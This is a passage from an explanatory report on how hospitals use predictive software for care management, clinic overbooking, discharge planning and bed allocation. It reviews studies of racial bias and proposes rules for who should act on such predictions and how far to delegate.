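Errors in individual patients' predicted risks can cancel out in a bed forecast, but they matter when a hospital uses those predictions to choose between patients. If a model gives two patients the same 30% risk when their true risks are 20% and 40%, the total is still right, but a hospital with only one place cannot tell from the model which patient needs it more.

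| Use | What the software predicts | Who acts | What the patient gains or loses | What a clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Next year's medical costs | Programme staff and the patient's own doctor | Extra nursing and appointments | The patient's details, if her score passes a cutoff |
| Appointment scheduling | Whether the patient will attend | The clinic's scheduling system | A slot of her own, or a shared one | Usually only the finished schedule |
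| Discharge planning | Whether the patient will leave soon | Case managers, nurses and doctors | Help with leaving, and possibly a shorter stay | The prediction, in some hospitals |
| Bed allocation | Which patients will arrive and need beds | The bed manager | A suitable ward, an unsuitable one or a wait | Usually only the bed chosen |

The best-known studies of these uses date from 2019 to 2023, so they are better evidence of how harm arises than of how common it is now. The 2025 hospital survey suggests that scheduling, at least, is still a common use.

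### Care management and the wrong target

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

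The hospital used two cutoffs. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctor information from their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them. It sent no prompts for patients with lower scores.

The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race as an input, and the health system treated that figure as a measure of need. Cost was a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. It doesn't always match need, because a very ill patient who can't take time off work to see a specialist may have low medical costs.

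Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The software predicted these lower costs accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a hospital that checked calibration against costs would have found little wrong. Checking scores against illness would have revealed the problem, because at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

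To measure the gap's effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a list without it, replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. According to the study's abstract, this would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is an upper estimate of what better software could achieve, because the simulation used illness that the hospital recorded afterwards, which no model can predict perfectly.

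A more realistic test was to train new models on the same data with different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
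| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by their number of chronic illnesses instead of their total costs nearly doubles the share of Black patients on the list. The new list covers less of the total spending, but it covers almost the same share of the costs of emergencies and hospital stays (18.2%, compared with 18.7%), and such programmes save money mainly by preventing those. The number of illnesses is also a proxy, since the sickest patients are not always the ones whom extra nursing would help most.

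The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. In a test, a new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include the change in a later version of the product.

### What the doctors' review corrected

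Doctors could correct the list, because the hospital asked them about every patient above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, about 1.3% of the sample, with those whom four other rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
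| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they may have corrected even less. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% is small enough to be due to chance, and the enrolled patients had no more chronic illness than randomly selected patients with similar scores. The doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that are not in the data, such as a patient's willingness to take part. Administrative rules also affected who could join.

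Like a ward doctor who responds to sepsis alerts, these doctors got no prompt about patients below the lower cutoff and could not detect a bias against a whole group by looking only at their own patients. Changing the target did far more than the review, but neither the doctors nor the programme's nurses could change it.

### Missed appointments and shared slots

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so many book two patients into the same slot. Software can choose the pairs by predicting how likely each patient is to attend.

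Suppose a clinic has four half-hour slots and five patients. Patients A and B each have a 90% chance of attending, and C, D and E each have a 60% chance. Two of the five have to share the third slot. If both arrive, one waits 30 minutes and delays the patient in the fourth slot.

If A and B share the third slot and C has the fourth, A and B will both arrive 81% of the time. The expected total wait is

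0.81 × 30 + 0.81 × 0.6 × 30 = 38.9 minutes

If D and E share the slot instead, both will arrive only 36% of the time, and the total falls to

0.36 × 30 + 0.36 × 0.6 × 30 = 17.3 minutes

Giving the fourth slot to A instead of C would raise this to 20.5 minutes, because A is more likely to attend and have to wait. Software that minimises waiting will therefore pair the patients with the lowest predicted chance of attending and schedule another such patient right after them.

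Only C, D and E now risk having to wait. If D arrives on time, she has a 30% chance of waiting half an hour, because E has a 60% chance of coming and the two are equally likely to go first. D would then be waiting because of a prediction that she would miss an appointment she kept.

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Patients, and doctors who see only the finished schedule, have no reason to suspect this disparity.

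The researchers tested several fixes. The table shows how much each one worsened the schedule, measured by a weighted total of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
| Give every patient the same chance of attending | None | 14% |
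| Leave out income, postcode and similar data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the patients expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant difference | 1% |

Leaving out postcode and similar data removes only part of the gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. The last method works best on both measures. It keeps the predictions and changes only what the software does with them, but it requires the clinic to use race openly. Some clinics will be reluctant to do that, and it raises legal questions.

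All of these methods still rely on overbooking. A clinic can instead use the same prediction to help patients attend. TechTarget reports that researchers at MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland used predicted attendance to decide which patients to help, with good results. Patients at high risk of missing an appointment then get extra support instead of a worse slot, and the clinic has less need to overbook.

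### Discharge lists and postcodes

Patients who are well enough to leave often stay because nobody has arranged transport, equipment or care at home. Case managers make these arrangements, but hospitals rarely have enough of them for every patient. UChicago News' *How algorithms can create inequality in health care* describes how analysts at University of Chicago Medicine predicted which patients were most likely to leave early, so that the hospital could assign case managers to them and remove any remaining obstacles.

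The analysts first used clinical data, then found that adding the patient's postcode made the model more accurate. The postcodes linked to longer stays were in poor and predominantly African American neighbourhoods, Linda Nordling writes in a report for Nature, which Low (2019) reposted in *How AI Could Further Health Care Inequality*. The list from the more accurate model would therefore have directed case managers towards patients from richer, whiter areas.

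Removing the postcode would reduce the problem but not fix its cause, which is that the model predicts who will leave early, while the hospital needs to know whose stay a case manager could shorten. Suppose one patient will go home on the third day with or without help, and another will stay for eight days, the last two spent waiting for someone to arrange care at home. The list ranks the first patient higher, although a case manager could shorten only the second patient's stay, by two days. In this example, helping the second patient is both fairer and more efficient.

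Clinicians' own discharge forecasts can also be inaccurate. On UCSF's hospital medicine service, estimated discharge dates were accurate as little as 62% of the time in 2023.

### Preparing for discharge and deciding on it

Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut, gives its predictions to clinicians as well as case managers. In *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that updates every morning with each inpatient's chance of going home within 24 and 48 hours, needing intensive care, and dying or moving to a hospice. Alerts mark patients who may leave soon in green and those at risk in red. More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use the tool in their daily reviews.

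The average stay fell by 0.67 days per patient after the hospitals adopted the tool. The network recorded about 105,000 departures from inpatient care in 2021, so a fall of that size for every patient would free about 70,000 bed-days a year, or roughly 190 beds. Na and colleagues expect a financial benefit of $55 million to $72 million a year.

That average does not show which patients went home sooner. If the gain came mostly from patients with family at home and good insurance, the tool could shorten the average stay while widening the gap that worried the Chicago researchers. The hospitals could check for this by comparing stays and readmissions across neighbourhoods.

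One patient's record shows why a green alert is not enough to decide whether someone is fit to leave. On 24 March 2023, the tool put this patient's risk of dying or moving to a hospice at 24% and raised a red alert. The patient recovered and went home on 28 March with a green alert. That morning, the tool gave only a 40% chance of discharge within 24 hours, so another night in the hospital seemed more likely than not.

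A 40% chance of discharge is high enough to justify preparing for it. If a case manager books home care and the patient stays, the case manager has wasted some effort but can usually cancel the booking. Sending a patient home too early can cause serious harm, so a clinician has to make the discharge decision after examining the patient.

Like the London admission forecasts, discharge predictions describe what hospitals usually do. In *Predicting inpatient flow at a major hospital using interpretable analytics* (2021), Bertsimas, Pauphilet and colleagues describe similar models they developed at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They warn against using the models to recommend discharge, because the models predict how long patients will stay under current habits and inefficiencies, not how long they should stay. If hospitals sent some patients home too early, a model will predict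 early discharge for similar patients.

Preparing for a discharge can still put pressure on the doctor deciding it. Once a case manager has booked the ambulance and a bed manager has promised the bed to someone else, a doctor who wants to keep the patient another night has to undo both. Na and colleagues report that combining the tool's predictions with the doctors' own allowed 10% to 28.7% more discharges, with fewer readmissions. This is encouraging, although patients selected this way may have been healthier. To check for pressure, a hospital could record how often doctors delay a discharge that staff have already prepared, and compare readmissions among patients who left with and without a green alert.

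### Choosing a bed

Bed managers have always decided which patient goes where. NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes a 14-week project at Kettering General Hospital in England to build software that suggests a bed for each patient and explains why. The bed management team would still choose the bed. One member of that team often heard colleagues say that "a bed is a bed", but knew that beds are not interchangeable.

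The developers compared two methods of allocating beds. "Greedy" allocation gives each patient the best bed free at the time. Monte Carlo tree search also accounts for who is likely to arrive over the next few hours. The developers used the greedy method in the version staff tried because it needed less computing power and its suggestions were easier to explain.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman with shortness of breath needs a bed, and one is free on the respiratory ward. The greedy method gives it to her. The other method might send her to a general ward and hold the bed for a sicker patient predicted to arrive within two hours. If the wrong ward would harm the sicker patient three times as much as it would harm her, holding the bed does less harm on average when the chance of that patient arriving is above one third. But she loses the better bed even if the sicker patient never arrives. The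 software needs some ratio between the two harms, and choosing that ratio is a clinical judgement.

A German study shows how such judgements can enter a model. In *Combining machine learning and optimization for the operational patient-bed assignment problem*, Schäfer, Walther and colleagues (2023) give the example of a woman who arrives as an emergency and waits in an overflow area, such as a corridor, until Saturday. Another bed becomes free sooner, but the hospital has reserved it for a man with a planned admission on Friday. The researchers reason that emergency patients are more willing to wait, while patients with planned admissions usually don't accept being left without a bed. This ranks patients by what they will tolerate, and an emergency patient may tolerate a corridor because she has no alternative. Ranking them by medical need could give her the earlier bed.

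Their method is also designed to balance nurses' workloads and keep each doctor's patients close together. On real hospital data, it improved the combined score by up to 3.3%. This score can improve even when some patients do worse, for example if doctors walk less but a few more patients wait in corridors.

Placing a patient on an unsuitable ward can harm her. Bertsimas and colleagues cite evidence that patients sent to a general ward because intensive care is full stay longer and are more likely to return. The nurses may be less familiar with the patient's condition, and her doctors may have to come from another part of the building.

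The Boston hospital has some evidence that predictions can help. It built its models into dashboards for the staff who place patients, and placements on another specialty's ward fell by 4%. The analysis compared the change after the dashboards were introduced with the change in a comparison group, which makes it stronger than a before-and-after study. It did not measure whether patients recovered better.

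Kettering produced only a demonstration, which ran on a virtual hospital built from past records. NHS England reports that the hospital had no central source of information on patient flow, and that staff would need an easy way to tell the software about new beds or changed wards. Until a hospital solves these problems, the bed manager has to correct the software's suggestions from her own knowledge, and she may know little about a patient's condition except what the ward has told her.

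### Comparing the tools with earlier practice

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that planners made the same choices before the tools existed, often by cruder rules. Clinics could double-book without predictions, and a bed manager could give the next free bed to whoever had waited longest. A planner's habits may also be harder to examine than software. Once outside researchers had access to the cost-based scores, they could measure the bias, and the manufacturer could test a fix on millions of patients.

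But a cruder rule can be fairer. In the scheduling tests, treating every patient as equally likely to attend produced a worse schedule but no racial gap. Software can also spread one mistake to far more patients than a planner can. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied cost-predicting tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

The care-management study doesn't show whom doctors would have enrolled without the software's ranking, because they already had the ranking when they chose.

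A better test would have planners record their choice before they see the software's. The hospital would then follow the planners in some randomly chosen weeks and the software in the others. It would compare which patients received the beds, visits or appointments, and how ill those patients were by a measure other than the one the software predicts. The comparison has to include the patients who missed out, since they bear most of the harm. It should also include a simple rule, such as counting each patient's chronic illnesses, which might do better than both.

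## Who receives the prediction and what they may do with it

A clinician should make any decision that changes an identifiable patient's care if nobody could undo the action before it did harm, or if judging it takes facts that only someone looking after the patient can gather. Operational staff can make the other decisions, within limits that clinicians help set. Whoever receives the prediction needs the power to act on it, and to stop the action if it turns out to be wrong.

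This rule classifies decisions rather than software, because the same score can inform both clinical and operational decisions. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a tool that predicts deterioration on medical wards. Nurses there used its risk information both to monitor patients, which is part of care, and to assign patients to nurses, which is a way of dividing work.

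### Separating the analysis from the decision

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and control rooms before hospitals did. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four functions a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different extent. In a typical bed forecast, software gathers and analyses the records, a bed manager chooses how many beds to hold, and ward staff prepare them.

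A tool's accuracy is a reason to automate the analysis. If a forecast is well calibrated, a hospital can stop counting likely admissions by hand, but it still has to decide whose operation to postpone when beds run out. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its effect on the workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people who work with it, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its actions.

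### Five tests

Five questions help to settle who should decide:

1. Does the action change what an identifiable patient receives?
2. Can someone reverse it before it does harm?
3. Does judging it require an examination, or facts missing from the record?
4. Do errors average out over many patients?
5. Can the recipient both act on the prediction and stop the action?

The question about reversal builds on Parasuraman and colleagues' point about consequences, and the question about acting and stopping draws on Gaube and colleagues' work on oversight. The other questions, and the way of combining the answers, are a proposal rather than established practice. No trial has tested the full set of questions.

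When a bed manager reserves five medical beds at six in the evening, nobody can name the patient who will use the fifth or the one who would have needed a sixth. By nine o'clock, two known patients may need the last respiratory bed, and only one can have it. Staff can then find out more about them, ask what they want and explain the decision to them. But harm to a patient whom nobody could have named is just as serious. A shortage of nurses can kill someone, so clinicians should help set the staffing rules in advance, even though they don't approve each shift.

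Asking only whether an action changes what an identifiable patient receives would send far too many decisions to clinicians. Ordering a wheelchair does change what a patient receives, but no doctor needs to approve it.

An action is reversible in practice if staff can notice and correct a mistake before it does harm. If an ambulance is due at two in the afternoon and a nurse finds at eleven that the patient has a fever, a five-minute call is enough to cancel it. If a bed manager sends a man to a ward without heart monitors at ten at night, and his doctor first sees him there at eight the next morning, the mistake lasts ten hours. A dangerous heart rhythm can kill him within minutes, so being able to send him back is little protection. Reversing an action can also do harm, for example when a confused patient has to move twice in one night.

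Patient records often lag behind the patient's condition. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) reports that staff often enter observations late or inconsistently, and that common early warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of serious events. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (2026) links many avoidable deaths to slow recognition of other signs that worry staff and families, such as changes in appearance or behaviour. Someone who can see the patient should make decisions that depend on such signs. If the record holds everything relevant, requiring a clinician's approval mostly adds delay.

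Some missing facts are not clinical. For example, the transport coordinator may be the only person who knows that the patient's daughter has the house key and works until six.

Hospitals can also record more of what nurses notice. A Dutch score based on nurses' worry has improved identification of patients at risk of critical illness. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system built on nurses' documentation. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or about one death fewer for every 250 patients. Bedside checks are still needed, but the trial suggests that hospitals should review who receives a prediction and what they may do with it as their records improve.

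When prediction errors can cancel out, as in a bed count, the hospital can check the totals. Somebody has to look at individual cases when the errors can't cancel out, such as when two patients share a clinic slot.

Gaube and colleagues write that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it, and they warn about arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The power to stop an action is separate from the power to take one. A ward nurse may be able to refuse a transfer but not to find the patient a better bed. The leaders at Hackensack could offer extra pay but often found no nurse to accept it. When the recipient of a prediction lacks either power, more training won't help, and the hospital has to change that person's authority or send the prediction to someone else.

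Operational staff decide when the action doesn't change an identifiable patient's care. If it does, but someone can reverse it in time and the record holds the relevant facts, operational staff may act within limits that clinicians have set. If the action can't be reversed in time or the record lacks relevant facts, a clinician decides, and operational staff may only prepare. The hospital should choose how to check the results based on how far errors average out. In every case, the decision-maker needs the power to act and to stop.

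At 4 p.m., the bed manager counts the 74-year-old woman with a 70% chance of admission as 0.7 of a bed. He may also provisionally assign her a respiratory bed, since he can release it with one phone call. The emergency physician decides whether to admit her and lists the kinds of ward that would be safe. The bed manager then chooses among those wards. Before the patient moves, the receiving nurse needs a chance to object, because the patient may now need more oxygen than she did when the physician made the list.

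### Ten decisions

The table applies the tests to ten common decisions. "Escalation" means passing a decision to someone with more clinical authority when predefined conditions are met. Licensing rules and staff roles differ between hospitals, so hospitals will need to adapt some entries.

| Decision | Main reason | Who decides | What the hospital may delegate | What triggers escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
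| Starting treatment | Needs an examination, and some harm is permanent | Treating doctor, or a nurse under a standing protocol | Repeat observations and agreed blood tests | Worse readings, or a nurse's or relative's concern at any score |
| Admitting a patient | Needs an examination | Emergency physician, with the receiving doctor | A provisional bed reservation | High prediction but no decision within an agreed time |
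| Declaring a patient fit for discharge | Hard to reverse once the patient is home | Ward doctor, or a senior nurse using set criteria | Medicines, paperwork and home care | A new symptom or an unmet criterion |
| Stepping down from intensive care | Can harm the patient who leaves | Intensive care doctor | A list for early review, and a search for ward beds | The ward objects, or a sicker patient needs the bed |
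| Choosing a ward | Reversible until the patient moves | Bed manager | Any ward on the clinician's list | No listed ward is free, or a nurse objects |
| Holding beds | Errors average out | Bed manager | Any number within an agreed range | Demand exceeds the range |
| Postponing an operation | Harm depends on the patient's condition | Surgeon, with the bed manager | A list of operations that need a bed | No operation can safely wait |
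| Calling in surge staff | No identifiable patient | Staffing coordinator | Offers of shifts up to a set budget | Nobody accepts, or a ward falls below its minimum |
| Overbooking a clinic | Harm falls on the patients who share a slot | Clinic manager, under rules agreed with clinicians | Double-booking of visits that can safely start late | An urgent visit, or a patient who has already waited |
| Ordering transport | Easy to cancel | Case manager or transport coordinator | Booking and cancelling | No discharge decision by the cancellation deadline |

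Staff can start preparing for a discharge when its predicted probability is still low, and the formula for a clinician's action threshold gives the cutoff. If a case manager books transport and the patient stays, she wastes 10 minutes. If she doesn't book it and the patient is ready to leave, the patient occupies a bed for another 180 minutes. If a minute of her time counts the same as a minute of bed time, booking is worthwhile when the probability of discharge is above 10/(10 + 180), or about 5%. Once an ambulance crew has set off, an unnecessary trip might waste 90 minutes, which raises the threshold to 90/(90 + 180), or 33%. The case manager can therefore book early without asking anyone, but the doctor should confirm the discharge before the crew leaves.

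Deciding who can leave intensive care is harder, because both the patient who leaves and the patient waiting for the bed can come to harm. *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge* (2012) recommends several categories of risk instead of a single threshold for readiness. The researchers defined low risk as a predicted chance of death below 0.1%, and 32% of patients qualified at discharge, with a reported false negative rate of 0.046%. Doctors had already judged these patients ready to leave, so the low error rate doesn't show that software could safely decide alone. The same score might be much less reassuring for a patient whom no doctor has yet considered moving.

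*Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge* suggests that software could notify clinicians of patients who are clearly ready for discharge, while decisions about high-risk patients would benefit from more detailed predictions. A hospital could use a list of the clearly ready patients to decide whom the doctor sees first on the morning round, and the bed manager could start looking for ward beds for them. The bed manager should also tell the doctor which patients are waiting for an intensive care bed, since their risk affects the discharge decision, but should not choose who leaves.

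### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation gives a named role the authority to act on a prediction within set limits, without a clinician's approval each time. A hospital can give software or operational staff more or less freedom, in four degrees:

- **Inform:** they pass on the prediction and leave the next step to the recipient, as with the London bed forecast.
- **Recommend and wait for approval:** they propose a particular action, which goes ahead only if someone accepts it, as with the nurse assignments at UCSF's infusion centres.
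- **Act unless vetoed:** they announce an action and carry it out unless someone objects within a fixed time.
- **Act and report:** they act at once and tell someone afterwards.

Only the last two arrangements are delegation in the strict sense, because the first two leave every action to someone else. The last three (acting after approval, acting unless vetoed, and acting then reporting) match levels five, six and seven on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. A person who must approve an action is in the loop, and one who can veto it is on the loop. A person who receives reports afterwards is on the loop only if she reads them in time to stop something.

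Giving staff a veto saves time, but a placement goes ahead if nobody responds. For example, software might place 200 patients a day, 10 of them on unsuitable wards, and give ward nurses 15 minutes to object. If the nurses see 80% of the notices in time and recognise nine in ten of the unsuitable placements they see, they stop about seven and three go ahead. If the software has to wait for approval, only one goes ahead, but 40 placements wait for a busy nurse. At an extra half hour each, those patients spend a total of 20 more hours a day waiting. A veto is reasonable if staff can safely correct an unsuitable placement the next morning. Otherwise, approval is better. In practice, nurses who have to approve 200 placements a day may start accepting them at a glance because of automation bias, which would narrow the difference in how many unsuitable placements go ahead.

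Letting a tool act first and report later can be the safest arrangement for calling help. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs directly to a rapid response team, which treats deteriorating patients outside intensive care. After the system was introduced, notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). This was a before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed.

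*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* explains that such a system might help because it automatically alerts a team elsewhere. When only the bedside staff can raise the alarm, a single missed sign can leave a patient without help. The alert does not commit anyone to a treatment, since a clinician still examines the patient before deciding what to do.

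A hospital can therefore delegate decisions to increase a patient's clinical attention more freely than decisions to reduce it. Software may summon a nurse without permission, but it should not cancel a nurse's visit because the score has fallen. This rule creates extra work. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which examines a British early warning score, describes how frequent alerts take up clinicians' time and attention. The software still needs a sensible threshold for calling a nurse.

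### Leiden: a prediction with no action attached

A deployment at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands shows what can happen when a hospital gives predictions to people who have no authority to act on them. *From prediction to practice* (Raven, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard in the hospital's emergency department, which has about 23,000 visits a year. The dashboard showed each patient's chance of admission soon after arrival and updated it every five minutes.

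Three focus groups of emergency physicians, nurses and consulting specialists helped the developers design the dashboard, and 22 people advised on training. The clinicians preferred not to have extra decision rules, so the predictions came without recommendations or required actions.

After four months, 25 staff members answered a survey. About half said they rarely used the tool, and 17%, or about four people, had never used it. The predictions had remained accurate and well calibrated, so poor model performance does not explain the low use. The sample is small, and people who ignored the dashboard may have been less likely to answer the survey.

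Nurses saw that the predictions could help with planning but had no authority to admit anyone. Physicians shared that authority with the receiving specialists but often waited for test results or a colleague's agreement. The hospital had no central bed coordinator with the authority to act in the meantime. Nobody reserved a bed or arranged an early transfer in response to a high predicted chance of admission, and wards were often too full to take the patient anyway.

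The dashboard also required a separate login outside the electronic health record at the start of each shift. Fixing that would have made the predictions easier to see, but nurses would still have had no action to take in response. After using the tool, staff were less likely to agree that a live dashboard could support their daily work, and the drop seemed greater among nurses than physicians.

The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1% during the deployment. The tool probably didn't cause this, because few people used it, the mix of patients had changed, and the adjusted analysis found no significant link.

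About a third of patients, some 21 a day, needed admission. An experienced nurse could probably identify the likely admissions among so few patients without software. The tool would have been more useful if a high prediction had allowed someone to reserve a bed before the specialist arrived. A bed manager could do that and leave the admission decision to the physician, since a reserved bed can be released with a phone call. Reserving early would have helped only when the hospital had a bed available.

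### The Low Bed Tool: a forecast that changed users

Developers at Westchester Medical Center Health Network in New York learned during the project that their forecast was going to the wrong people. The first version of their Low Bed Tool could not predict sudden surges in the emergency department (Overfelt, 2021, *OK, Computer*). Many surges follow accidents or disasters, which do not show up in hospital records beforehand.

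The developers still forecast beds but gave the next version to different users, clinicians in care management and utilization management, who coordinate care and review whether patients still need to be in the hospital. It forecasts capacity and occupancy in four hospital units three and five days ahead and updates daily. That lead time suits people who arrange home care or nursing home places, which can take days, but it would be of little use to an emergency physician with patients already waiting in the corridor.

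The new users did not trust the figures at first. One said they seemed "a little off" but could not explain why. The developers investigated, found problems with data from different departments, and agreed with the users on how to handle them. The vague suspicion was worth following up, though it would have been a poor reason to override a particular forecast.

*Enhancing the Value to Users of Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Singer, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) draws on 37 interviews about this tool and another that predicts readmissions. It concludes that developers and users should together revise both the software and the work around it, from choosing the problem to refining the finished tool. The interviews show how the tool came to suit its users but don't measure whether it improved care. Users reported shorter waits, and one executive said the children's units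 never had capacity problems "except at flu season", when they would most need a good forecast.

By consulting users, Westchester's developers found people whose jobs already included acting on such forecasts. Leiden's developers also consulted their users, so consultation alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Kaiser Permanente: a prediction with a protocol

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, set a fixed sequence of actions to follow its predictions. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. At two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. At the other 19 hospitals in Northern California, Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses who worked remotely.

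*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a process in which a remote nurse reads the record of any patient whose risk reaches 8% and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who may start urgent treatment, transfer the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then checks that the staff have followed the protocol.

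If the model is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 patients with an 8% risk will not deteriorate within the 12 hours. The remote nurses' screening spares ward staff some of the alerts for these patients. *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two a day at each of the 21 hospitals.

Kaiser also paid for nurses to respond to alerts. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses. At 40 hours a week each, that is just enough to keep one nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week, with no allowance for holidays or illness. These nurses had no regular patients. Within three hours of an alert, they had to assess the patient, consult the doctor and record what they had done,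 and they did so more than 90% of the time.

The riskiest part of the remote nurse's job is deciding that an alert needs no visit. She can send a colleague to examine the patient, but if she dismisses the alert, she relies on a record that may be out of date. A hospital that copies this arrangement should therefore track what happens to patients whose alerts its remote nurses dismiss.

Kaiser introduced the system at the 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 that would have triggered an alert had the system been running. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system, and the researchers estimate that it avoided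 three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients.

Extra attention to patients who triggered alerts might have harmed others, so Escobar and colleagues also followed patients who never triggered one. Mortality among these patients did not rise, although their hospital stays were very slightly longer.

The study can't show which part of the programme helped. Kaiser did not randomise patients, and it chose the order in which most hospitals joined for operational and geographic reasons. The researchers found no clinically significant change in the treatments patients received, so they could not explain how the programme would have saved lives. They accept that a broader change in hospital culture may have been responsible. The result also comes from a closely integrated system with insured patients, and a small hospital could not spread the cost of remote nurses over 21 sites.

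At the alert threshold, the model flagged only 49% of deteriorations, so ward staff still needed to notice the rest themselves and call for help without waiting for an alert.

Escobar and colleagues contrast their result with that of an automated early warning score at another hospital system, where ward nurses largely ignored the score and neither mortality nor intensive care admissions changed. The comparison suggests that a response protocol matters, but the two systems also used different scores.

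A later study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), deals better with differences between patients. It compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill. In four medical units at one hospital, alerts triggered a joint response by nurses and doctors. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the intervention reduced the combined rate of rapid response team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and its plausible range is wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points. Some of the reduction may also have occurred because doctors who had already come in response to an alert did not need to call the rapid response team.

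### What to put in writing

A written delegation should specify the limits, the escalation trigger, the response time, the fallback and the review of overrides before anyone acts on a prediction. For example, a delegation could cover reserving a bed before the admission decision, a step missing at Leiden.

The document should name a role, the patients and actions it covers, and when its authority ends. For example, a hospital might allow the evening bed manager to reserve up to three medical beds for adults with at least an 80% chance of admission, but the manager must release a bed as soon as a doctor decides to send the patient home. The rule for releasing beds matters about as much as the rule for reserving them, because if each of three patients has exactly an 80% chance of admission and the outcomes are independent, the hospital will need all three beds only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8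 × 0.8).

Staff should be able to recognise an escalation trigger without interpreting it, so "no suitable bed within 30 minutes" works better than "significant delay". The trigger also should not depend on the score alone. The United Kingdom introduced Martha's Rule after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff did not act on her family's concerns. Under the rule, anyone who is alarmed about a patient, including a relative, can start an urgent clinical review. The same principle would let a porter or bed manager who thinks a patient looks worse stop a transfer and call a nurse.

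The hospital must then compare the expected number of escalations with the staff time available. Twelve escalations in an evening, at 20 minutes each, take four hours of somebody's shift. If nobody has that much time, the hospital must add staff or narrow the criteria that trigger escalation, because otherwise staff will decide informally which escalations to ignore.

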